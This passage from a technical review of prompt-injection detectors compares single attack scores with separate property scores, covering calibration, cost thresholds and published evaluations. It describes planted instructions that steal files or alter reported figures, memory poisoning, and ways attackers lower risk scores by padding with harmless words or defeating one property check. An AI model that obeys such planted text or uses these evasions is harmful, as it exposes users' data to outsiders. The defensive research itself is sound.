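A single score may combine evidence that a text contains an instruction, that the instruction doesn't match the user's request, and that it is harmful. The score's meaning then depends on how often these properties occur together in a domain.

In an extreme case, the score depends only on whether the text contains an instruction. Suppose every attack contains one, and so do 10% of the benign training texts. With equal numbers of attacks and benign texts in training, a calibrated detector gives every text with an instruction a score of 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The table shows what this score means in three domains where one text in 1,000 is an attack.

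| Benign texts with instructions | Chance of an attack after the odds correction | Actual chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10%, as in training | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 1.0% | 0.12% |

The corrected score is half the actual chance in the first domain and eight times the actual chance in the last. An operator who knew the domain of each text could fit a separate correction for each domain. The average score in each domain would then be right, but an ordinary setup step and an attack in the same domain would still get the same score.

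If the detector gave a separate score for "contains an instruction", the move from 10% to 80% would just be a change in that property's base rate. The odds correction could account for it, provided that texts with and without instructions each looked the same as before. The developer could also check the result with a small sample, since 500 texts from a domain where 80% contain instructions would include about 400 positive examples and 100 negative ones.

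The other properties are harder to check, because labellers need to see the user's request to judge one of them, and harmful instructions are rare. If one text in 1,000 contains a harmful instruction, a sample of 500 will probably contain none. Separate scores let a developer see which part of the detector has gone wrong, but only for properties with enough labelled examples of texts that have the property and texts that don't.

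### Calibrating rare labels

Developers have to measure the calibration error separately for each label. Suppose a detector gives a score of 0.8 to 100 texts for one property and to 100 texts for another. The first property holds for 60 of its texts and the second for all 100. If the developer puts all 200 judgements in one bin, 80% are positive and the calibration error is zero, although the score is off by 0.2 for each property. Henning, Hofmann and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Estimate Whether You Have Found Several Needles in a Haystack* that pooling labels can hide errors in this way.

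Measuring a rare label separately leaves the higher bins almost empty, because most texts get a score near zero. On a collection of news articles with 103 topic labels, Henning and colleagues found that 73% of the non-empty bins held ten or fewer articles. In a bin of five texts, one mistake changes the share of positives by 20 percentage points. Putting the same number of texts in each bin doesn't solve this, because nearly all the bins then contain only scores near zero, while the last one mixes weak and strong positive predictions.

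One solution is to divide the texts at a score of 0.5, split each side into bins with equal numbers of texts, and give every bin the same weight, so that positive predictions count as much as negative ones. On news articles, this reduced the share of very small bins from 73% to 22%, but no choice of bins can make up for a lack of positive examples.

Common ways of training on rare labels can also make calibration worse. The table shows the calibration errors, in percentage points, that Henning and colleagues measured on the news articles with their own version of ECE. Frequent labels had at least 1,000 positive training examples and rare ones fewer than 100.

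| Training method | Frequent labels | Rare labels |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.0 | 8.3 |
| Repeat texts with rare labels | 5.1 | 11.8 |
| Give positive examples more weight, according to label frequency | 6.3 | 20.4 |
| Focal loss | 3.4 | 6.3 |

Giving positive examples extra weight works like raising their base rate in the training data. If a positive example counts ten times as much as a negative one, an ideal classifier learns odds that are ten times too high, which a developer can correct by dividing them by ten. Focal loss instead gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies correctly with high confidence. It improved calibration and classification on the news articles, but Henning and colleagues did not test injection detectors.

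Researchers have also tried to improve guard models' calibration through training. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training guards to treat reworded versions of a text alike reduced expected calibration error (ECE) by 35% to 40% in Llama Guard models. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports an average ECE of 0.0875 for its own guard, the lowest in its comparison, while some of the strongest classifiers gave less reliable probabilities. *ProbGuard* (2026) trains a guard to estimate the risk that a language model will produce an unsafe reply.

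We found no study that compares the calibration of single-score and multi-label injection detectors. Liu and colleagues tested guard models only on safe and unsafe labels because the models' harm categories differed. In the closest study, *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) compare one score for suspicious structure with separate scores for its components, such as attempts to override instructions or imitate a system message. However, they did not measure calibration error for either version, and the separate scores come from hand-written rules rather than human labels for each text.

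## Whether combined property scores beat a single score

### The argument for one number

If a deployment can only block a text or let it through, it needs just one number for each text: the probability *p* that the text is an attack, given everything the system knows. Let *C*_miss be the cost of letting an attack through and *C*_alarm the cost of blocking a harmless text. Letting the text through then costs *p*·*C*_miss on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)·*C*_alarm. Blocking is cheaper when

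*p* > *C*_alarm / (*C*_alarm + *C*_miss).

If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should block every text with *p* above 1%. No rule that combines separate property scores can do better on average, because *p* already accounts for all the information in those scores about the text. The same is true if the operator sets a maximum FPR instead of estimating how much worse a missed attack is. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a threshold on *p* catches at least as many attacks as any other rule with the same FPR. Akinrele and Gowda also describe injection detection as choosing a threshold when one kind of error is worse than the other.

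Real detectors only estimate *p*, and their calibration errors show how far off they can be. Training on labels for separate properties might improve the estimates. The argument also assumes that all missed attacks are equally harmful, but an attack that steals a file does more harm than one that promotes a book.

### Deployments with different costs

A single score can be adjusted for some differences between deployments. An operator can raise the threshold if false alarms are especially harmful, or lower the estimated odds of an attack if attacks are rarer. But one score cannot serve two deployments that should rank the same texts in opposite orders.

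Suppose text X has a 2% chance of containing an instruction to send the user's file to an outsider, and text Y has a 40% chance of containing a planted promotion. Blocking either text causes a loss of one unit. For a shopping assistant, a biased recommendation causes a loss of five units, but the instruction in X has no effect because the assistant can't access files. For an office assistant, a stolen file causes a loss of 1,000 units and a biased recommendation causes a loss of one. The table shows the average loss from letting each text through.

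| Text | Shopping assistant | Office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| X, 2% chance of file theft | 0 | 20 |
| Y, 40% chance of a promotion | 2 | 0.4 |

The shopping assistant should block only Y, and the office assistant should block only X. If a detector scores Y above X, the office assistant can't block X without also blocking Y. If it scores X above Y, the shopping assistant can't block Y without also blocking X. With a separate score for each kind of attack, each operator can weight the scores by how much each attack matters in its own application, then add them up. Each operator still bases the decision on one number, but the detector's developer can't calculate that number in advance for everyone. Meta's first Prompt Guard had two attack labels, which gave operators a limited version of this choice until Meta merged them.

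Separate scores also let an operator match the response to the problem. The system could log an instruction that seems to serve the request, ask the user to confirm one that seems to fall outside it, and block one that would send out private data. An operator can also set several thresholds on a single score, each with its own response, but the response then depends only on how suspicious the text is.

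Asking for confirmation can create a lot of work for people. In *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol*, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026) audited their own system, CASCADE, which allows a text, refers it to a person or denies it. They tested it on 5,000 texts, of which 1,521 were harmless. One version denied 23 harmless texts and referred another 155, so its FPR was 1.5% counting only denials and 11.7% counting referrals too. It referred 68.5% of all the texts, most of them attacks, and the counts imply that it denied at most 6% of attacks outright. Adding a language model as a reviewer turned 1,492 referrals into denials. The reviewer examined about a third of the texts and took 2.5 seconds for each.

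### Combining yes-or-no properties

The simplest way to combine several alarms is to block a text if any of them goes off, but the false alarms add up. If five independent alarms each have an FPR of 1%, the combined FPR is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. To keep the total at 1%, each alarm would need an FPR of about 0.2%. In *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), adding one alarm to a detector raised the number of attacks caught in a small deepset test from 1 to 14 out of 60. The added alarm caused no false alarms on the 56 harmless texts in that test, but on NotInject it raised the number of false alarms from 3 to 13 out of 339.

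An operator can instead require several properties to hold at once. Suppose a detector labels 30% of harmless texts as containing an instruction, 10% as outside the user's request, and 20% as harmful if obeyed. The labels on the 30% may be correct, since many harmless texts do contain instructions. Suppose also that each property score catches 90% of attacks. The table shows the results if the three scores are independent, both among attacks and among harmless texts.

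| Block if | TPR | FPR | False alarms per attack caught, at one attack in 10,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any property holds | 99.9% | 49.6% | 5,000 |
| The text is outside the request | 90% | 10% | 1,100 |
| At least two properties hold | 97.2% | 9.8% | 1,000 |
| All three hold | 72.9% | 0.6% | 80 |

Requiring all three removes most of the false alarms, but the system then misses more than a quarter of the attacks.

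The scores in this example can't really be independent, because an instruction has to be present before it can fall outside the request or do harm. If the detector's scores follow this logic, the 10% of harmless texts flagged as outside the request and the 20% flagged as harmful both lie within the 30% flagged as containing an instruction. They make up one third and two thirds of that group. Even if these two properties are independent within the group, the detector flags all three properties in 0.3 × 1/3 × 2/3, or 6.7%, of harmless texts, about eleven times the 0.6% in the table. Without any assumption about how the scores overlap, the FPR of the all-three rule could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, and its TPR anywhere from 70% to 90%.

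In Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş's records, two detectors' false alarms overlapped more than chance would predict. Of 1,521 harmless texts, a standalone rule engine flagged 92, and the larger pipeline flagged or referred 178. Both raised alarms on 35 texts, compared with about 11 if the alarms had been independent. Requiring both alarms would have produced a false positive rate of 2.3%, rather than the 0.7% expected under independence. Blocking on either alarm would have produced a rate of 15.5%, slightly better than the expected 17.0%. Some overlap was likely because both detectors relied partly on text patterns. A developer can measure the combined error rate directly by running the complete rule on test texts.

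### Learned weights

A rule that counts properties gives them all equal weight, although some are much stronger evidence than others. If the scores are independent, the right weights can be calculated from their error rates. A property that holds multiplies the odds of an attack by TPR / FPR, and one that doesn't hold multiplies them by (1 − TPR) / (1 − FPR). In the example, "outside the request" multiplies the odds by 9 when it holds and divides them by 9 when it doesn't, while "contains an instruction" multiplies them by only 3 when it holds.

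A rule that blocks any text with two of the three properties ignores which two the detector found. If the detector finds a harmful instruction that falls within the request, the odds of an injection rise by a factor of 1.5 (3 × 4.5 / 9). If it labels a text harmful and outside the request but misses the instruction, they rise by a factor of about 5.8 (9 × 4.5 / 7). The rule blocks both texts, although the evidence against the second is almost four times as strong.

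Logistic regression can learn from labelled texts how much weight to give each property score. It adds up the weighted scores to estimate the log odds of an attack, and it can give less weight to scores that mostly repeat one another. But a plain sum can't express a condition, such as counting harm only when the instruction falls outside the request. The developer has to add terms for combinations of properties to do that.

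Akinrele and Gowda's hand-weighted rules for suspicious structure include such terms. An attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, and a sign of evasion, such as a request for encoded output, adds 2.8. If both occur, the text gets another 2.0. A prompt that tells the model to ignore its instructions and encode a secret word in Base64 therefore scores 8.4. Step-by-step wording adds 0.4, but only alongside stronger evidence. The rules also subtract a point when a text merely discusses system prompts or injection. This deduction doesn't apply if the text shows any sign of an override, so the article in (b) wouldn't get the deduction if the attack phrase it quotes contained one.

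### How attackers can exploit the rule

When a system requires every property to hold, an attacker has to defeat only one of the scores. Suppose attackers learn to word their instructions so that the harm score catches 10% of them instead of 90%. In the independent example, the TPR falls from 73% to 8% for the all-three rule and from 97% to 83% for the two-property rule, and it barely changes for the any-property rule. A single score doesn't solve this problem, because the attacker still has to push only one number below the threshold.

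Some attacks lack one of the scored properties even when the attacker does nothing to disguise them. Chang and colleagues point out that an attack can change only the content of the agent's answer and still let the agent finish the user's task. Such an attack passes both a check for unauthorised actions and a check that the task was completed. The invoice containing an instruction to report $50 instead of $500 is close to this case.

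Attackers can also change a property that looks like a fixed fact about the system, such as whether a source is trusted. An attacker can hide an instruction in a trusted file or write a rule into the agent's memory, which may have the same effect later if the system trusts its memory. A system that blocks instructions only from untrusted sources would miss both.

### Two classes or three in AlignSentinel

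A threshold on the true probability is the best rule for a fixed block-or-pass decision, so extra labels can improve that decision only by improving the estimate of the probability. A fair test must compare two detectors that use the same texts, inputs and model and differ only in their training labels. Jia and colleagues ran such a test on AlignSentinel, the detector they published in February 2026.

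AlignSentinel uses a language model's attention values, which show how strongly the model connects each token of a tool output to each token of the user's request. It collects one value per attention head for every pair of tokens. The simpler of its two versions averages each head's values over all pairs, and a small neural network turns the averages into probabilities for three classes: misaligned instruction, aligned instruction and no instruction. Tool outputs assigned to the misaligned class count as attacks. The other version processes each pair before averaging.

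GPT-4o wrote the training and test data, which cover eight subject areas with ten imaginary agents in each. Every agent has about 400 tool outputs, half of them with misaligned instructions and a quarter in each of the remaining two classes. The researchers trained on eight agents per area and tested on the other two.

For the comparison, they merged aligned instructions and texts without instructions into one class and retrained the simpler version. The table gives averages over the eight areas for indirect attacks, and the results of three rival detectors.

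| Detector | FPR | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| AlignSentinel, two classes | 1.3% | 0.4% |
| AlignSentinel, three classes | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| DeBERTa, trained on the same texts with two classes | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| AttentionTracker | 8.6% | 14.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.0% | 88.9% |

Splitting the harmless class removed more than half of the false alarms. Jia and colleagues explain that aligned and misaligned instructions can use similar words, so giving aligned instructions their own class makes the difference clearer in training. But the two-class version of AlignSentinel made far fewer errors than AttentionTracker, which also uses attention values, and missed far fewer attacks than DeBERTa. Most of AlignSentinel's lead therefore came from other parts of its design and from training on this kind of data.

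The gain from the third class is also uncertain. On 3,200 harmless test texts, false alarms fell from about 40 to about 16, and half of that fall came from one subject area, teaching. The published rates are rounded to whole percentages, and the paper doesn't report how much they vary between training runs. A summary table in the same paper gives the three-class version an average false positive rate of 2% and a miss rate of 4%, and the paper's tables differ from each other by more than the effect of the labels.

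The synthetic data may also be too easy to show why the user's request matters. DeBERTa read only the tool output, yet it caught 95% of the attacks with an FPR of 0.6%, so most of the misaligned instructions must have been recognisable without the request. In one example, a user looks for shoe coupons and the tool returns an instruction to role-play a resale scam. The README in (a) would be a harder test because whether it is harmless depends on the request. On OpenPromptInjection, a benchmark by other researchers, the simpler three-class version had an FPR of 3% to 15%, depending on the language model that supplied the attention values. Jia and colleagues did not report a two-class version for that benchmark.

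AlignSentinel's final decision still depends only on whether it classifies the text as misaligned. Its experiments support training with more labels, but they don't test whether an operator benefits from seeing several scores.

Changing a detector's input can affect its results about as much as changing its labels. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) describes a detector that reads a user's question together with a retrieved document. On 659 test records, it caught 99.4% of attacks with a false positive rate of 2.6%. Without the question, it caught 98.7% and the false positive rate rose to 3.8%. The detector could evidently recognise most of these attacks from the document alone.

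When the researchers paired each document with an unrelated question, the false positive rate rose to 8.5%. Some of these extra alarms may have been reasonable, because the researchers kept the original labels even though an instruction that fits one question can be irrelevant to another. Liu's results are another reason for caution, because general language models that saw the user's request did worse than the best text-only detectors.

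### Attack stages in an email agent

Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, split the label by how far an attack got. They used records from LLMail-Inject, the contest in which people attacked an email assistant, and gave each submission six yes-or-no labels:

1. The assistant retrieved the email.
2. The email got past the defences.
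3. The assistant called the email tool.
4. The destination was the one the attacker wanted.
5. The content was what the attacker wanted.
6. The whole attack succeeded.

Only 0.72% of the 461,640 submissions succeeded completely. A classifier that always predicted failure would be right more than 99% of the time, so accuracy is useless for this label.

The researchers' detector uses logistic regression to combine several kinds of evidence into a single risk score. A text classifier and a set of rules detect signs of an attack, and separate classifiers predict the stages. Action and context checks compare the user's request with the retrieved email, for example to find an instruction to send a message that the user never asked for.

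The table shows what each part contributed at a strict threshold, which the researchers set to keep false alarms on NotInject low. Mean F1 is the average over five benchmarks, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation over three splits of NotInject into training, threshold-setting and test data. The NVIDIA benchmark contains only attacks on agents.

| Evidence used | Mean F1 | NotInject FPR | Recall on NVIDIA | F1 on BIPIA |
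|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text and rules | 0.281 ± 0.149 | 0.9% | 4.0% | 0.182 |
| Stage scores, no action and context checks | 0.348 ± 0.096 | 1.8% | 12.4% | 0.183 |
| Action and context checks, no stage scores | 0.386 ± 0.024 | 0.9% | 2.3% | 0.735 |
| Stage scores with action and context checks | 0.406 ± 0.057 | 2.1% | 2.3% | 0.732 |

The experiment does not clearly show that the stage labels helped. They raised mean F1 by 0.067 over text and rules, but the spread of the text-and-rules result was more than twice that. Adding the stage scores to the action and context checks raised mean F1 by 0.020, with a spread of 0.057.

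Adding the action and context checks to the stage scores raised F1 on BIPIA by 0.549 but apparently hurt results elsewhere. Mean F1 across the five benchmarks rose by only 0.058. If the mean weights them equally, the BIPIA gain alone would have raised it by 0.110, so F1 on the other four must have fallen by about 0.065 on average. Recall on the NVIDIA attacks also fell, from 12.4% to 2.33%. At a more lenient threshold, a version with stage scores caught every NVIDIA attack and reached a mean F1 of 0.643, but it flagged more than a quarter of the NotInject prompts.

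The full detector did better than ProtectAI v2, the strongest of five published detectors, which had a mean F1 of 0.216. Hashmi and colleagues also prompted GPT-4.1 mini, without training it for the task, to give a single score estimating the probability of an attack. With its threshold also set on NotInject, GPT-4.1 mini had a higher mean F1 than the full detector, caught 75.2% of the NVIDIA attacks, and made six false alarms on NotInject, compared with the full detector's seven. The full detector did better on BIPIA, by 0.732 to 0.625, and it can run locally without calling a language model for every email.

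A language model's results as a judge depend heavily on its prompt. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama 3.1 8B caught 11% of indirect attacks with a basic prompt, 46% with three examples and 93% when told to act as a security analyst. The last prompt also made it flag 18.9% of benign texts overall and 91.1% of benign BIPIA emails. A single comparison between a judge and a set of property scores is therefore weak evidence about whether splitting the label helps.

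Hashmi and colleagues also found that most stages were hard to predict when the attacks changed. They trained on the contest's first phase and tested on its second, which had different attacks. F1 for predicting a tool call was 0.527 on a random split of the data but 0.077 on the second phase. F1 for predicting complete success fell from 0.167 to zero.

The researchers concluded that later stages are easier to predict, because F1 for a correct destination after a tool call stayed at 0.939. However, the AUC for that prediction was only 0.625, not far above chance. The high F1 and low AUC together suggest that the destination was nearly always correct once the assistant had called the tool, so a classifier could get a high F1 by always predicting yes.

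The choice of training texts mattered more than the stage labels. On one split of the data, the detector trained with NotInject examples reached a mean F1 of 0.451 and flagged none of the 113 harmless test texts. When trained without those examples, it had a mean F1 of 0.038 and flagged six of the harmless texts.

There is some evidence that the stage scores and the action and context checks made the detector less dependent on exact wording. When the researchers replaced three contest-specific strings, including the target email address, in 500 attacks, recall fell from 82.4% to 55.4% for text and rules, but only from 92.8% to 91.6% for a version with most of the stage scores and the action and context checks.

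Attackers who knew the learned weights could also lower the risk score by adding harmless words such as "please", "creative" and "minutes", which reduced recall. Random padding from benign emails did not reduce recall. In a weighted sum, enough evidence that a text is harmless can outweigh the evidence of a planted instruction.

### One structural score or its components

Akinrele and Gowda's May 2026 study comes closest to testing one total against separate scores for the same text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, an encoder similar to DeBERTa, to detect attacks and then froze it. They used logistic regression to combine its output with their structural rules in two ways. One version received only the total number of points. The other received a separate score for each component, so it could learn how much weight to give each one.

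The table shows the share of attacks caught at an FPR of 1%, averaged over three divisions of the training data.

| Test set | RoBERTa alone | With one total | With separate components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sources as the training data | 55.1% | 56.3% | 56.3% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 43.6% | 45.6% | 45.6% |
| Injections and NotInject | 11.1% | 10.1% | 27.9% |
| A standard injection benchmark | 10.0% | 9.9% | 11.8% |

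The total score and the separate components did equally well on the first two test sets, and the components did slightly better on the standard benchmark. On the set with NotInject, where the harmless texts contain words common in attacks, using the separate components nearly tripled the share of attacks caught. This result was fairly stable across the three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.7 percentage points for the total and 3.8 for the components.

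But the advantage largely disappeared at less strict thresholds. At an FPR of 5%, the version with separate components caught 44.5% of the attacks in the NotInject set, compared with 43.0% for the version with one total. The set has 339 harmless texts, so an FPR of 1% allows only three false alarms, and a few unusual texts can determine where the threshold falls. All three training runs used the same test texts, so the standard deviations don't reflect this uncertainty.

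Neither version was the best detector for that set. DeBERTa alone caught 35.2% of attacks at an FPR of 1%, although its results varied widely between runs (standard deviation 19.2 points). A simple word-frequency model caught 23.2%. Adding flags for suspicious phrases to the word-frequency model cut its recall to 1.1%, and adding either form of the structural score barely changed that. Extra scores can make a detector worse when they respond to words that also appear in the harmless texts.

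### Other comparisons that change the labels

No published study appears to compare an injection detector trained on a single label with one trained on several yes-or-no properties of the same texts while holding everything else constant. In *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks*, Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues (2026) varied the labels on a related task, finding attacks in the descriptions that tell an agent what a tool does. They used 485 malicious descriptions from a benchmark and benign ones from public software repositories.

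Several models reached an F1 of 100% with two classes, so more detailed labels could not have improved the score. With seven classes, the best model's F1 was 90.6%, but that score also counts mistaking one type of attack for another as an error, which wouldn't affect a decision to block. The two-class task may have been easy because the malicious and benign descriptions came from different sources.

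Research on content moderation offers some support for finer labels on a single scale. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge images, requests and replies. Replacing the training labels "safe" and "unsafe" with five ordered levels of safety improved results more than any later refinement of the scoring method.

For requests and replies, the levels reflect how much three existing safety models agreed. Texts that all three classified as unsafe went into the top level, and disputed texts went into the middle ones. This is similar to training personal-attack classifiers on the share of raters who saw an attack, which earlier work found improved the classifiers. The extra levels reflect uncertainty about one judgement, so they don't show whether scoring separate properties would help.

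More labels can also make a model less accurate. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) reports that language models labelled hate speech more accurately as the number of labels fell from six to two. Removing "offensive" helped most, which fits the trouble human annotators had with similar labels. Some improvement was inevitable, though, because a model can't mix up two categories once one is removed. The comparison doesn't show which set of labels would lead to better decisions about removing comments.

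*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared single guard models with a system of five specialists, such as one for cyberattacks and one for agent safety. A router chooses which specialists examine a conversation, and the system labels it unsafe if any of them finds a violation. On data from the same sources as the training set, a single guard and a specialist system with a router of the same size were almost equally accurate at telling safe from unsafe, at 89.17% and 89.21%.

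On data from other sources, the specialist system's accuracy was 86.8%, two points above the best single guard. Both had an F1 of 66.1% for unsafe conversations, but the specialist system was better at naming the type of violation, with an F1 of 53.1% against 46.4%. It also had a different architecture, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting the labels.
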